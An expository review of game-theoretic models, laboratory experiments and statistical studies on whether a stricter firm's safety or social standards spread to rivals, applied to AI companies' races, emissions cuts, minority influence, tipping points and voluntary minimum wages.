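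Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to citizens and would cost each of five firms $10 million. Campaigning for it would cost the citizens $20 million, so they would campaign and come out $80 million ahead. Now suppose the firms adopt a weaker voluntary standard that is worth $80 million to citizens and costs each firm $6 million. The law would add only another $20 million, which is what the campaign would cost, so the citizens would gain nothing by campaigning. (If the standard were slightly better, campaigning would leave them worse off.) They don't campaign, the law doesn't pass, and each firm saves $4 million.

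One firm would not do this alone, since it would have to spend $30 million to avoid a law that costs it $10 million. But once the other four have joined, the fifth has a good reason to join too. If it stays out, the voluntary standard is no longer good enough to prevent a citizens' campaign, and the firm pays $10 million under the law instead of $6 million. The threat of a law turns a social dilemma into something closer to a coordination problem. It also limits how much firms offer, because none gains by doing more than is needed to prevent a campaign.

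The citizens in this example end up no worse off than with the law, and Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which such restraint benefits everyone once the cost of influencing policy is counted. But it can also do harm. If campaigning cost $60 million instead, a voluntary standard worth $40 million to the citizens would be enough to prevent the law. The standard might cost each firm $2 million, and the safeguards might benefit people abroad, who have no part in the campaign, as much as they benefit the citizens. Preventing the law would then save the firms $40 million and the citizens $60 million in campaign costs, but citizens and foreigners together would lose $120 million in protection.

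The model has no legislators who learn from the voluntary standard and write it into law, as some have done with AI companies' policies.

Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (2000) models two firms that sell products of different quality when a regulator is about to set a minimum. If the better firm can commit to its quality before the regulator acts, the regulator chooses a weaker minimum, and society is worse off than if the firm had waited.

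The earlier market with 100 customers suggests why the better firm would want this. With qualities of 7 and 4, that firm earns about $102 in revenue. A law that forced its rival up to 6 would make the two products close substitutes and cut the better firm's revenue to about $40, even though that firm already exceeded the legal minimum. The regulator may have less reason to be strict once the better firm has fixed its quality. A strict minimum normally raises the quality of both products, because the better firm improves its own to keep it distinct from its rival's. If the better firm can no longer do so, the law raises only the rival's quality, and a strict standard achieves less. Lutz and colleagues take their result as a warning about long delays after a legislature has ordered a standard, because delays give firms time to commit to a quality.

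### When one country cuts emissions first

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked a similar question about countries. Every country benefits from the others' emission cuts but pays only for its own, and each further cut is worth a bit less than the one before. If one country cuts more than its narrow interest requires, further cuts become less valuable to the others, so they cut less.

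*Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann 2004) gives a version with five countries. When all act selfishly, country 1 cuts emissions by 30 units and the others by 47 each, for a total of 218. If country 1 comes to care more about the environment and cuts 40, the others reduce their cuts to 46 each and the total rises to 224, so country 1's 10 extra units add only 6 to the total. If country 1 is still selfish but moves first, it cuts only 18 because it knows the others will make up part of the difference, and the total falls to 211.

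Hoel also finds that a unilateral cut can backfire if negotiations follow, because it weakens the bargaining position of the country that made it. A simpler case than Hoel's illustrates the idea. Two countries each gain 10 from every unit of cuts made anywhere, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. Without an agreement, each cuts 10 units and has a net gain of 150. If they agreed to cut 20 each, both would gain 200. But suppose that before the talks one country commits itself to cutting 16 whatever happens. Without an agreement, the other still cuts 10 and gains 210. No agreement to cut equal amounts can give it more than 200, so it declines, and the two countries cut 26 units in total instead of 40.

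This depends on the early cut being unconditional and on the countries being limited to equal cuts. If the first country would have gone back to 10 when the talks failed, the other would have faced a choice between 150 and 200, and would have signed. Schelling made a similar point about coalitions that restrain themselves without asking for anything in return. If the countries can agree on unequal cuts, and split the gains by John Nash's standard bargaining rule, the first cuts about 22 and the second about 18. The total hardly changes, but the first country bears more of the cost.

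Hoel also assumes that the other countries learn nothing from the early cut. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003) drops that assumption. In its model, no country knows at first how expensive it is to cut emissions, but the cost is similar everywhere, and one country can pay to find out. If that country announces that cutting is cheap, the others have no reason to believe it, since every country would like the others to cut more. Making a deep cut itself is more convincing, and the others may then cut more as well. The country that goes first tends to be the one with the highest hopes of how others will respond, so it will often be disappointed, a problem similar to the winner's curse in auctions.

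*Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers* (Golombek and Hoel, 2004) finds that when leading countries cut their emissions, emissions elsewhere need not rise in response if the cleaner methods those countries develop spread abroad. The same would apply to AI safeguards if rivals can copy them cheaply.

### Races to build AI

The AI models add a prize for finishing first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) considers *n* teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there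 is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *δ* raises its chance of winning by *δ*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now has a more dangerous AI, at an expected cost of *δ*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

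*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the danger entirely with two teams, but only brings it down to 60% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information raises the risk of disaster. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, *e*, so a team with a small lead takes large risks to keep it.

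The paper doesn't model a stricter group, but its payoffs make it easy to add one. If two teams know nothing about capabilities, with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and one commits to complete safety, the other can win with less risk, so it raises its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The committed team also benefits, because it still wins a third of the time and any AI it builds is safe. With five teams, the other four still have to beat each other, so they raise their safety only from 0.20 to 0.25. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75%, and the committed team wins about one race in 5,000.

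Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, are more hopeful, because they think many AI companies would like to take fewer risks than competition pushes them to. They name five factors that make cooperation likelier: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss if others don't, little advantage in being the only careless company, and a bad outcome if everyone is careless. These fit into a single inequality. A company that believes its rival will be careful with probability *q* does better by being careful itself when

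*qR* + (1 − *q*)*S* > *qT* + (1 − *q*)*P*.

Here *R* is the company's payoff if both it and its rival are careful, *S* if it alone is careful, *T* if it alone is careless, and *P* if both are careless. With payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2, the company does better by being careful only if the chance that its rival will be careful is above two-thirds. Raising *S* to 1, perhaps because shared safety research makes care cheaper, lowers this threshold to one half. If *T* rises from 4 to 6 instead, the company does better by being careless even if its rival is certain to be careful. Askell and colleagues recommend joint research, outside oversight, incentives to meet safety standards, and correcting misconceptions about AI development that make cooperation harder.

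*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which strategies spread by imitation. The race is similar to the one Fernández Domingos and Han later ran with human players. Unsafe teams advance *s* steps for each step by a safe team. Safe teams also pay a cost, while unsafe teams risk a setback that wipes out their own gains. When the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way, two teams are jointly better off being safe if the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But imitation favours safe behaviour only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe teams move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between the two, unsafe development takes over even though everyone would be better off if all teams were safe.

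Below 33%, the model favours the unsafe teams, since the gains from their speed outweigh the losses from setbacks. This assumes that a setback hurts only the team that took the risk, which is a poor description of an engineered pandemic. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) found that punishing all risky behaviour can hold back useful innovation. They proposed letting teams choose whether to sign a binding pledge to act safely, and punishing only those who signed and then broke it. This gave socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races they examined, whether peers or an institution did the punishing.

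A safety pledge deters cheating only if someone might notice a breach. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives unsafe teams a chance of being exposed, after which nobody adopts their product. If teams share each round's market in proportion to their speed, an unsafe team that is one and a half times as fast as a safe rival gets 60% of the market. If safety costs 5% of the market's value, a team facing a safe rival gains more in that round by cheating than by staying safe only when the chance of exposure is below 25%.

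Recent models disagree about whether companies can restrain themselves. Gan is mostly pessimistic. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the winner's prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer would own anyway, where *N* is the number of developers. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize has to be more than 3 times that amount, and with five, more than 15 times.

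Spreading better safety techniques also reduces risk less than one might hope. If safety research became 25% more productive for everyone and the three developers kept their pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the lower danger leads them to raise their research share from 50% to 61% of computing power, so the probability falls only to 66%. Gan finds a similar effect when every developer has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The probability falls to 54% if they keep racing, and to 4% if a common rule also sets their pace. This matters for the race to the top because publishing safety techniques is one of the main ways it is supposed to work.

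Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more encouraging result with two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. Once the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race, or they can pace themselves by waiting for safety knowledge to catch up and then advancing no faster than it does. If racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, pacing would raise their profits by 10% a year. The extra 10% from racing isn't worth it if the disaster risk is equivalent to more than 10% a year.

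Preferring that outcome doesn't guarantee it. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone), but pacing, or lasting restraint by both, is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, so two firms in identical circumstances could end up in either. When the risk is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. Faster progress on safety and more patience about profits favour pacing. Secrecy discourages it, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

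### Why the models disagree

In most of these models, rivals only partly match a stricter firm's standard, and the firm's example influences them less with each additional competitor. Gan and Hoel also conclude that a rule binding everyone achieves more than restraint by one party. The models differ mainly in how one firm's caution affects the next firm's incentives.

In Hoel's model, each country's emissions cuts partly substitute for the others', so when one country cuts more, the rest cut less. In the race with a committed team, that team's caution reduces the pressure on its rival, which then becomes more cautious too. Both effects probably occur in AI safety. If one company pays for research that every company can use, the others have less reason to do their own. If it releases models more slowly, a rival may feel able to spend another month on testing.

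Whether a stricter firm wants a stricter law depends on what the law would do to its rivals. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the law raises the rivals' costs and the stricter firm benefits. In a market like the one Lutz and colleagues describe, the law improves the rival's product, so the stricter firm has to cut its price. A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of its motives unless one knows which effect is larger in its market.

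Gan's disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is the sharpest, and it comes mostly from timing. Gan's developers each choose one pace and keep it, so a developer that slows down can't make its restraint conditional on what others do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can speed up again, so a firm that stops holding back risks losing its rival's restraint too. Timing also helps explain why Armstrong and colleagues found information dangerous while Fudenberg and Koh want more of it. A team that chooses only once can use what it learns about a close rival only to cut its own safety, while a firm that can respond later can use the same knowledge to check that its rival is still holding back.

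## Laboratory experiments on minorities, leaders and backlash

In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe how outsiders respond to a stricter group, whereas in formal models they have to assume it. But most participants are students, and most experiments test changes that are much easier to make than changes to a company's safety practices.

### Two people who call a blue slide green

In 1969 the psychologists Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux tested whether two people could make four others doubt what colour they were seeing. Each group of six passed a colour vision test and then called out the colours of 36 slides, all blue. Two of the six were working for the experimenters. In some groups this pair called every slide green, and in others they called 24 green and 12 blue. According to the study notes site tutor2u, the sample was 172 women.

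*Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) reports that the other participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time when the planted pair was consistent. The figure was 1.25% when the pair was inconsistent and 0.25% in groups with no planted members. Macmillan's *Minority Influence* reports that 32% of participants said "green" at least once with a consistent pair, compared with 8% with an inconsistent one.

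Moscovici and Lage repeated the experiment in 1976 and added groups in which four planted members faced two participants. Participants answered "green" 40% of the time when facing a consistent majority and 10% of the time when facing a consistent minority. With an inconsistent majority the figure was still 12%, so the majority's size made up for its inconsistency.

A minority may have more influence if it follows a consistent pattern than if it repeats one answer. In another experiment that Butera and colleagues describe, the planted pair gave one answer for bright slides and another for dim ones. Participants thought this pair was more confident than a pair who said "green" every time, and followed it more often.

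A lone dissenter can also make people less likely to follow a majority without persuading them to agree with the dissenter. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students judged the lengths of lines after hearing everyone else in the room give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with it about a third of the time. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, recount that conformity fell to 13% when one other person answered correctly. It also fell sharply when the dissenter was even more wrong than the majority. By analogy, a company that breaks with its industry's usual practice may make it easier for others to do so too, though they won't necessarily change in the way it hoped.

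Latane and Wolf argue that minorities and majorities exert the same kind of influence in different amounts, and that each additional person adds less than the one before. In one of the experiments they cite, 1,008 people on a university campus signed under "yes" or "no" to questions about local newspapers. A single earlier signature converted about 20% of those who would otherwise have disagreed with it. The curve fitted to the results reaches about 62% with 12 signatures, so the next 11 added about twice as much as the first. With a tipping point, by contrast, early adopters have little effect until there are enough of them. The difference probably arises because the people signing gained nothing by matching one another.

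### What people admit to and what they absorb

Moscovici came to believe that majorities produce public compliance while minorities change what people privately think. His most striking evidence was an experiment on afterimages, the colours people see on a white screen after staring at a slide. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reported that when a minority called a blue slide green, participants' afterimages shifted towards the colour a green slide would leave. Other researchers soon cast doubt on this. One team found the same shift when a majority called the slide green, and another found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Robin Martin later noticed that the original slide let through a lot of green light, so anyone who stared harder at it would see the shift. With a pure blue slide, the afterimage moved the other way.

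A meta-analysis of 97 experiments supports a weaker version of Moscovici's idea. Wood and colleagues published it in 1994, and *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarises it. People exposed to a minority's argument agreed with it to a small or moderate degree, about as much in public as in private. They moved significantly further on indirect questions, where they were less aware that an answer would align them with the minority. For example, if the minority had argued that corporations are mainly to blame for pollution, an indirect question might be whether individuals are. Majorities won more agreement than minorities on direct questions, but not on indirect ones.

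People seem to avoid siding with a minority even in private. This reluctance was greatest when the minority was an unusual social group. When the experimenters described the minority only as a percentage of the population, people agreed with it about as much on direct questions as on indirect ones. If companies behave similarly, a rival may adopt part of a stricter group's practice while rejecting the pledge it came from, and the rival's public statements will understate the group's influence.

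Public agreement can also make a group seem more influential than it is. In a 1980 experiment described by Wood and colleagues, Allen and Wilder told participants that a unanimous majority would never go out of their way to help someone if it meant giving up some pleasure. Participants took "go out of their way" to mean risking their lives, and then agreed. Similarly, a company could endorse a "responsible" approach to AI but interpret "responsible" so that it doesn't have to change anything.

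### A quarter of the group

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known test of whether a committed minority can change a human group's convention. The researchers recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people at random, showed both the same picture of a face and asked each to type a name for it. Both earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw their partner's answer but not who the partner was or how many people were in the group. They had no incentive to get the whole group to agree, but each group soon settled on one name.

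At that point, people working for the researchers all began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the end. The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, this committed minority made up less than 25% of one group and 25% or more of the other.

The old name survived in all five groups with smaller minorities, the largest of which was 21%. By the final round, an average of 6% of the uncommitted players in these groups were using the new name. In the other five groups, where minorities ranged from 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the uncommitted players switched. In one pair of groups, the failed minority and the successful one differed by one person. The results from these ten groups place the tipping point somewhere between 21% and 25%, a range Centola and colleagues did not test.

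They had predicted a tipping point of about 25% from a simple model in which each person remembers the last 12 names their partners used and types the most common one. The model is otherwise the same as the one in which Xie and colleagues found a tipping point of about 10%. In a large population, this rule raises the tipping point to 24.2%.

Matching pays the same with either name, so a player who knew what everyone was typing would switch only if more than half were using the new one. A smaller minority can succeed because players judge by their last 12 partners, and chance makes some of those samples misleading. When a quarter of the group is committed, about 3% of the others will at any moment remember enough "Marys" to switch. They start typing "Mary" themselves, so the remaining players see it more often and more of them switch. Below the tipping point, too few people switch to keep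 this going, and those who do soon meet enough users of the old name to switch back. Longer memories make misleading samples rarer. If people remember 100 partners, the minority has to be about 40%, which suggests that a long-established practice is harder to overturn.

Switching was also as easy as possible in the experiment, because typing one name took no more effort than typing another and everyone earned as much after the change as before. A stricter standard usually requires continuing extra expense or effort, which raises the tipping point.

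Centola and colleagues also let people in their model prefer one name. If matching on the old name pays twice as much, a person switches only after seeing the new name more than eight times in 12, instead of more than six. In a large population, their rule then requires a minority of about 43%, well above 25%, although they describe the minority needed to overcome such a bias as only marginally larger. If the new name pays twice as much, less than 10% is enough. The 25% figure applies to the special case in which people don't care which norm they follow, and Centola and colleagues warn against treating it as universal.

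### The same game with language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had AI agents play a similar game. Each population had 24 copies of one language model, or 48 for Llama 3. Pairs of agents chose between the letters Q and M, each gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its last few rounds. The researchers started every population in full agreement on one letter and then added agents that always chose the other.

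The share of committed agents needed to change the letter ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 agents that began with Q switched to M without any committed agents. Before the agents had any history, none of the models showed a significant preference between the two letters. A preference developed during play because agents reacted differently to the same record of successes and failures depending on the letter.

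The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a letter carries no moral weight, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current AI agents would treat a safety norm. Still, the critical share ranged from zero to two-thirds even though the payoffs for Q and M were identical, so a small and apparently irrelevant preference for one norm can matter more than the size of the minority.

### Groups that stay with a bad norm

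*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied groups that, unlike Centola's, stood to gain by changing and had no planted members. In the experiment, 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, played in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, players met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then, one after another, players began to earn more from green, until everyone did, and they all knew this was happening.

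If two partners chose different colours, both paid a penalty, and a player's penalty grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour. The first people to switch therefore paid the most. Let *b* be what a player gains from choosing the preferred colour and *p* the largest possible penalty. The tipping point is then

0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*.

The tipping point falls from 43% to 30% when the gain rises from 14% to 40% of the maximum penalty. The researchers tried nine versions of the game, with six groups in each.

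| Version | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | about 40% | 1 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Bonus for the four most persistent users of the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
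| Information about which colour most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| A poll on which colour people prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |

VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* reports that the share choosing green never exceeded 20% in the baseline groups, even though nearly everyone would eventually have been better off if all had switched. Letting players set the penalty made little difference. Those who still preferred blue set it high to deter others, and later many who preferred green did the same to avoid the losses of a messy transition.

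The poll produced the most encouraging result for a stricter group. It let players see that others also wanted green, and five of the six groups then switched, even though nobody's payoffs had changed. In a coordination problem, public endorsement can therefore help even before anyone changes their conduct. Faster news of what others were doing, however, reduced attempts to start a change, probably because would-be leaders quickly saw that hardly anyone was following.

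The bonus produced leaders in all six groups but brought about change in only three. It did nothing for people who were slightly less willing to go first, and a cascade needs them too. Most of those who tried to start a change, including those who succeeded, would have earned more if everyone had kept choosing blue.

### Leaders who give first

In both games, a player gains by switching once enough others have switched. In the public goods game, which economists use to study social dilemmas, a player never gains by contributing, however many others do. In a common version, four people each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens on each token given, while the group gains 0.6.

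Some experiments let one person contribute first, in view of the others. Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by Example With and Without Exclusion Power in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, found that groups with such a leader contributed more than groups whose members all chose at once. The increase was larger when the leader could also exclude people from the group. Leaders made groups better off, but most groups failed to appoint one when members had to agree on the appointment.

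Followers in these experiments usually give more when the leader gives more, but less than the leader does. If the leader adds one token and each of the three followers responds by adding *k*, the leader gets back 0.4(1 + 3*k*) tokens, which is more than the one token added only if *k* is above 0.5. If each follower adds 0.7 tokens, the leader gains 0.24. If each adds only 0.3, the leader loses 0.24 while each follower gains 0.46.

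Partial matching also helps explain why contributions tend to decline over repeated rounds. If people give 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, a contribution of 20 tokens in the first round falls to about 8 by the fifth and fewer than 3 by the tenth, even if nobody decides to stop cooperating.

Gächter and Renner (2018), in *Leaders as Role Models and "Belief Managers" in Social Dilemmas*, found that a leader's generosity helps prevent the decline mainly at the start. The leader's first contribution strongly affected what followers gave and what they expected of one another. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to what other followers had done earlier than to the leader's current contribution, and the leader could hardly correct a bad start. This suggests that the first few outsiders to respond to a stricter company may matter more than how long that company keeps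 up its example.

AI developers have no close equivalent to the ability to exclude others. One developer cannot expel another from the industry, although a government or a large customer can refuse to buy from a developer.

### Resentment of people who do better

Players in Centola's groups couldn't tell who was committed, so they had nobody to resent, but stricter groups in real life usually identify themselves. When people in the second experiment by Wood and colleagues learned that a minority group they wanted to distance themselves from shared their opinion on an issue, they moved away from that opinion.

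The way a minority words its position also affects how people respond. In experiments from the 1980s, Gabriel Mugny gave people texts by environmentalists, antimilitarists and other minorities. Some versions insisted "absolutely" on an extreme position on every theme, while others softened the wording on some themes. Readers thought both kinds of author equally consistent, but the softer versions generally won more open agreement. Butera and colleagues also report that, in a small set of studies, people moved away from a minority's position when it seemed rigid and dogmatic. A stricter group may therefore do best to hold firmly to its own standard without demanding that everyone else adopt all of it.

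In one experiment in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008), participants took part in a task with a racist slant and then learned about someone who had refused to go along with it. They disliked that person, but people who had only watched did not. Participants disliked the rebel because they believed the rebel would look down on those who had complied, and the dislike disappeared when they had first described a trait or value that was important to them. On this evidence, a company that refuses to release a model without a safeguard would irritate rivals that have already released one without it, while customers and potential employees might admire the company.

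Minson and Monin (2012) found a similar reaction to vegetarians in *Do-Gooder Derogation*. When asked what words they associated with vegetarians, 47% of participants gave negative ones, and those who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior gave words that were more negative. In a second study, meat eaters rated vegetarians lower if they had first imagined what vegetarians thought of them. However, both papers measure liking, and people who find vegetarians annoying can still eat less meat because of them.

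*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a public goods game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. After each round, players could see what the others had contributed and pay one token to deduct three from any of them. Players in every city punished people who gave little. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, many also punished people who had given at least as much as they had themselves, while in Boston and Melbourne hardly anyone did. Where such punishment was common, allowing players to punish raised contributions much less.

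Punishment of generous players was more common in societies where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Some of it was probably revenge by low contributors who suspected the generous players of having punished them earlier. If so, generosity alone may provoke less hostility than generosity combined with attempts to discipline others. Similarly, a company that only follows a stricter standard may provoke less hostility than one that also lobbies to impose it on its rivals.

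### From students to firms

Centola's team decided which groups would have a large minority, so a common cause is unlikely to explain the difference in results. Several effects are also likely to run in the same direction in companies. People switch more readily when they lose little by switching, when they know that others want to switch, and when they don't feel judged by the minority.

The sizes of these effects are much less likely to carry over. The sessions in San Diego lasted less than 75 minutes and paid an average of $36.10, and the norm players had to abandon was only minutes old. Centola's committed players worked for the researchers and could keep typing "Mary" however often they failed to match. A company has to pay for its own commitment, as did the students who switched to green early and mostly lost money.

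Anonymity could bias the results in either direction. Rival companies can build reputations, negotiate and hold grudges for years, unlike students who will never knowingly meet again. This gives companies more ways to cooperate and to retaliate. They can also sign a contract or ask a government to bind them all, but most of these games leave out those options.

A company's decisions also pass through managers, lawyers and a board. An executive may copy a competitor's safeguard because customers ask for it, despite resenting the competitor's moral tone, or may leave out a safeguard they admire because of the cost. The experiments include no customers, employees or investors, so they can't test whether these people reward the stricter group. Testing that requires evidence on how real firms respond when a competitor raises its wages or changes its policies.

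## Statistical studies of other industries

Between 2014 and 2023, Walmart, Amazon, Target and dozens of other American employers set company-wide minimum wages above the legal minimum. The federal minimum had been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and Amazon's minimum from November 2018 was $15. Economists can treat each of these companies as a stricter group and compare what nearby employers paid before and after the company set its minimum.

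### Did other employers match the higher wage?

The first published study of this question, *Spillover Effects from Voluntary Employer Minimum Wages* (Derenoncourt, Noelke and colleagues, 2021), initially found that higher wages spread to other employers, but the effect disappeared when the researchers corrected a flaw in their method. They had used millions of online job advertisements to study the wage floors of five large retailers. According to NBER's *The Effects of Major Retailers Raising Their Minimum Wages* (2021), the researchers originally found that when Amazon's average wage rose by 10%, other employers in the same labour market advertised wages 2.3% higher, and that the most common response was to match Amazon's $15 minimum exactly.

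The flaw could affect almost any study of whether laggards catch up. Suppose a warehouse advertises wages between $13 and $17 an hour, with an average of $15. If researchers happen to see it in a month when it offers $13, they class it as an employer that Amazon's wage floor should affect. Its next advertisement will probably be closer to $15, which looks like a response to Amazon even if its managers never noticed the announcement. Statisticians call this mean reversion. For the same reason, an AI company that scores badly in one safety rating will tend to score better in the next, whatever its rivals do.

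In *Voluntary Minimum Wages*, Derenoncourt and Weil (2024) used payroll records for about 18 million hourly workers at more than 4,000 firms to study 20 wage floors at five retailers, each with over 150,000 employees. A national floor of $15 raises pay much more in areas where the retailer pays $11 than where it already pays $15, so they calculated the percentage by which the retailer would have to raise its average wage in each area to comply. For example, if four workers earn $12, $14, $16 and $18 an hour, a $15 floor requires raises of $3 and $1, which add $4 to a total of $60, a gap of 6.7%. If the floor influenced other employers, their wages should have risen more in areas where the gap was larger.

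The retailers raised wages as they had promised. At those that adopted a $15 floor, 60% to 80% of workers had earned less than that, and within months nobody did. The rate at which workers left fell by about 15%. But wages at other employers hardly moved. Even at workplaces that had recently hired from the retailer, the estimates rule out a rise of more than about 0.02% for every 10% increase in the retailer's wages. The published version, *Voluntary Minimum Wages* (Derenoncourt and Weil 2025), uses a second source of payroll data and describes the spillovers as small and often negligible.

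The hiring records suggest why. Fewer people left the retailers, so other employers could hire fewer people from them. But the retailers also had fewer vacancies to fill, and the other employers found enough staff elsewhere that their total hiring did not fall. Derenoncourt and Weil contrast this with research by Staiger and colleagues on nurses at US veterans' hospitals, which found that a 10% pay rise led neighbouring hospitals to pay about 1.9% more. Hospitals can't easily replace nurses with workers from other industries. The market for AI researchers is probably more like the one for nurses.

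The study's main weakness is its limited coverage. The database covers less than a quarter of American hourly workers, and its median firm employs about 1,900, so small shops that might have struggled to find staff are mostly missing. The comparison group also excludes the five retailers, so if Target raised its wage floor because Walmart had, the study would record two events and no spillover. Companies announced 23 new or higher floors in 2021 alone, and Derenoncourt and Weil think the big retailers may well have been responding to one another nationally. The retailers may also have been responding to a labour shortage, or to the "Fight for $15" campaign that unions and other worker groups had run since 2012. The study did not try to separate these explanations.

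### When a rival's shareholders vote for reform

*Peer effects of corporate social responsibility* (Cao, Liang and Zhan, 2019) uses close shareholder votes to study how competitors respond when a company adopts a stricter standard. Investors in American companies can propose that the company cut its emissions, for example, or treat its workers better. A company where such a proposal wins 50.1% of the vote should be much like one where it wins 49.9%, so any later difference between the two companies' competitors probably comes from the vote. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, approximates the ideal experiment, in which researchers would make randomly chosen companies adopt a stricter standard and then observe their competitors.

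According to an earlier draft of their paper, Cao, Liang and Zhan collected 1,407 votes held between 1997 and 2011 and identified each company's competitors by comparing the product descriptions in annual reports. In May 2010, for example, a proposal on greenhouse gases passed at the power company IDACORP with 51.2% of the vote, while one on carbon dioxide failed at the coal company Massey Energy with 45.6%. They then tracked the competitors' scores from KLD, a ratings firm that raises companies' scores for good practices and lowers them for harms.

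In the year after a proposal narrowly passed at a company, its competitors scored 0.16 points higher than the competitors of companies where a proposal had narrowly failed. The scale runs from −4 to 4, but most companies' scores are close together, so 0.16 is nearly 40% of the standard deviation. Competitors also improved in the area the proposal addressed. After a vote on the environment, only their environmental scores rose significantly. Companies of similar size that did not compete with the voting company showed no significant change, which makes a general trend a less likely explanation.

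The competitors improved less than the score suggests. KLD counts good practices and harms separately, and the score rose because of the good practices. Competitors launched new programmes, but pollution, labour disputes and the other harms that KLD records did not fall significantly. Some competitors also responded when the voting company had apparently not carried out the proposal, though they responded more when it had. In terms of the four degrees of spread, the evidence is good for policy and some visible practice, but weak for any change that would have required a company to stop doing something harmful but profitable.

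The estimate's reliability depends on the close votes. Only 945 of the 38,630 observations follow a proposal that passed, and the main estimate uses 135 close votes. It includes 5,507 observations of competitors, but all the competitors of one company share the same vote, so the sample contains far less independent information than its size implies. Halving the range of votes that count as close reduces the estimate to 0.10.

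The outcomes of close votes may not be as random as they look, either. *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (Bach and Metzger, 2019) found that managers win more close votes than chance would suggest. An earlier draft, *Are Shareholder Votes Rigged?* (2016), counted about 75% more proposals that ended just below 50% than just above it. Managers can see the running tally before the meeting and look for extra support, so the companies where proposals narrowly pass may be those whose managers didn't mind losing. However, the proposals in these papers concerned corporate governance, and the distortion appeared only on topics that managers typically opposed and professional voting advisers supported, such as removing takeover defences. Cao and colleagues found no significant sign of the pattern in their own votes, but so few of their proposals passed that the test could easily have missed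 it.

Cao and colleagues changed their explanation of why competitors responded. In the draft, they found that competitors' shares did worse when a proposal passed, and took this as a sign that competitors were copying one another without much thought. In the published article, they report that the losses fell on the competitors that would find it hardest to catch up, and conclude that companies were responding to a competitive threat. The second explanation fits better with the wage study, in which employers that faced no threat did nothing.

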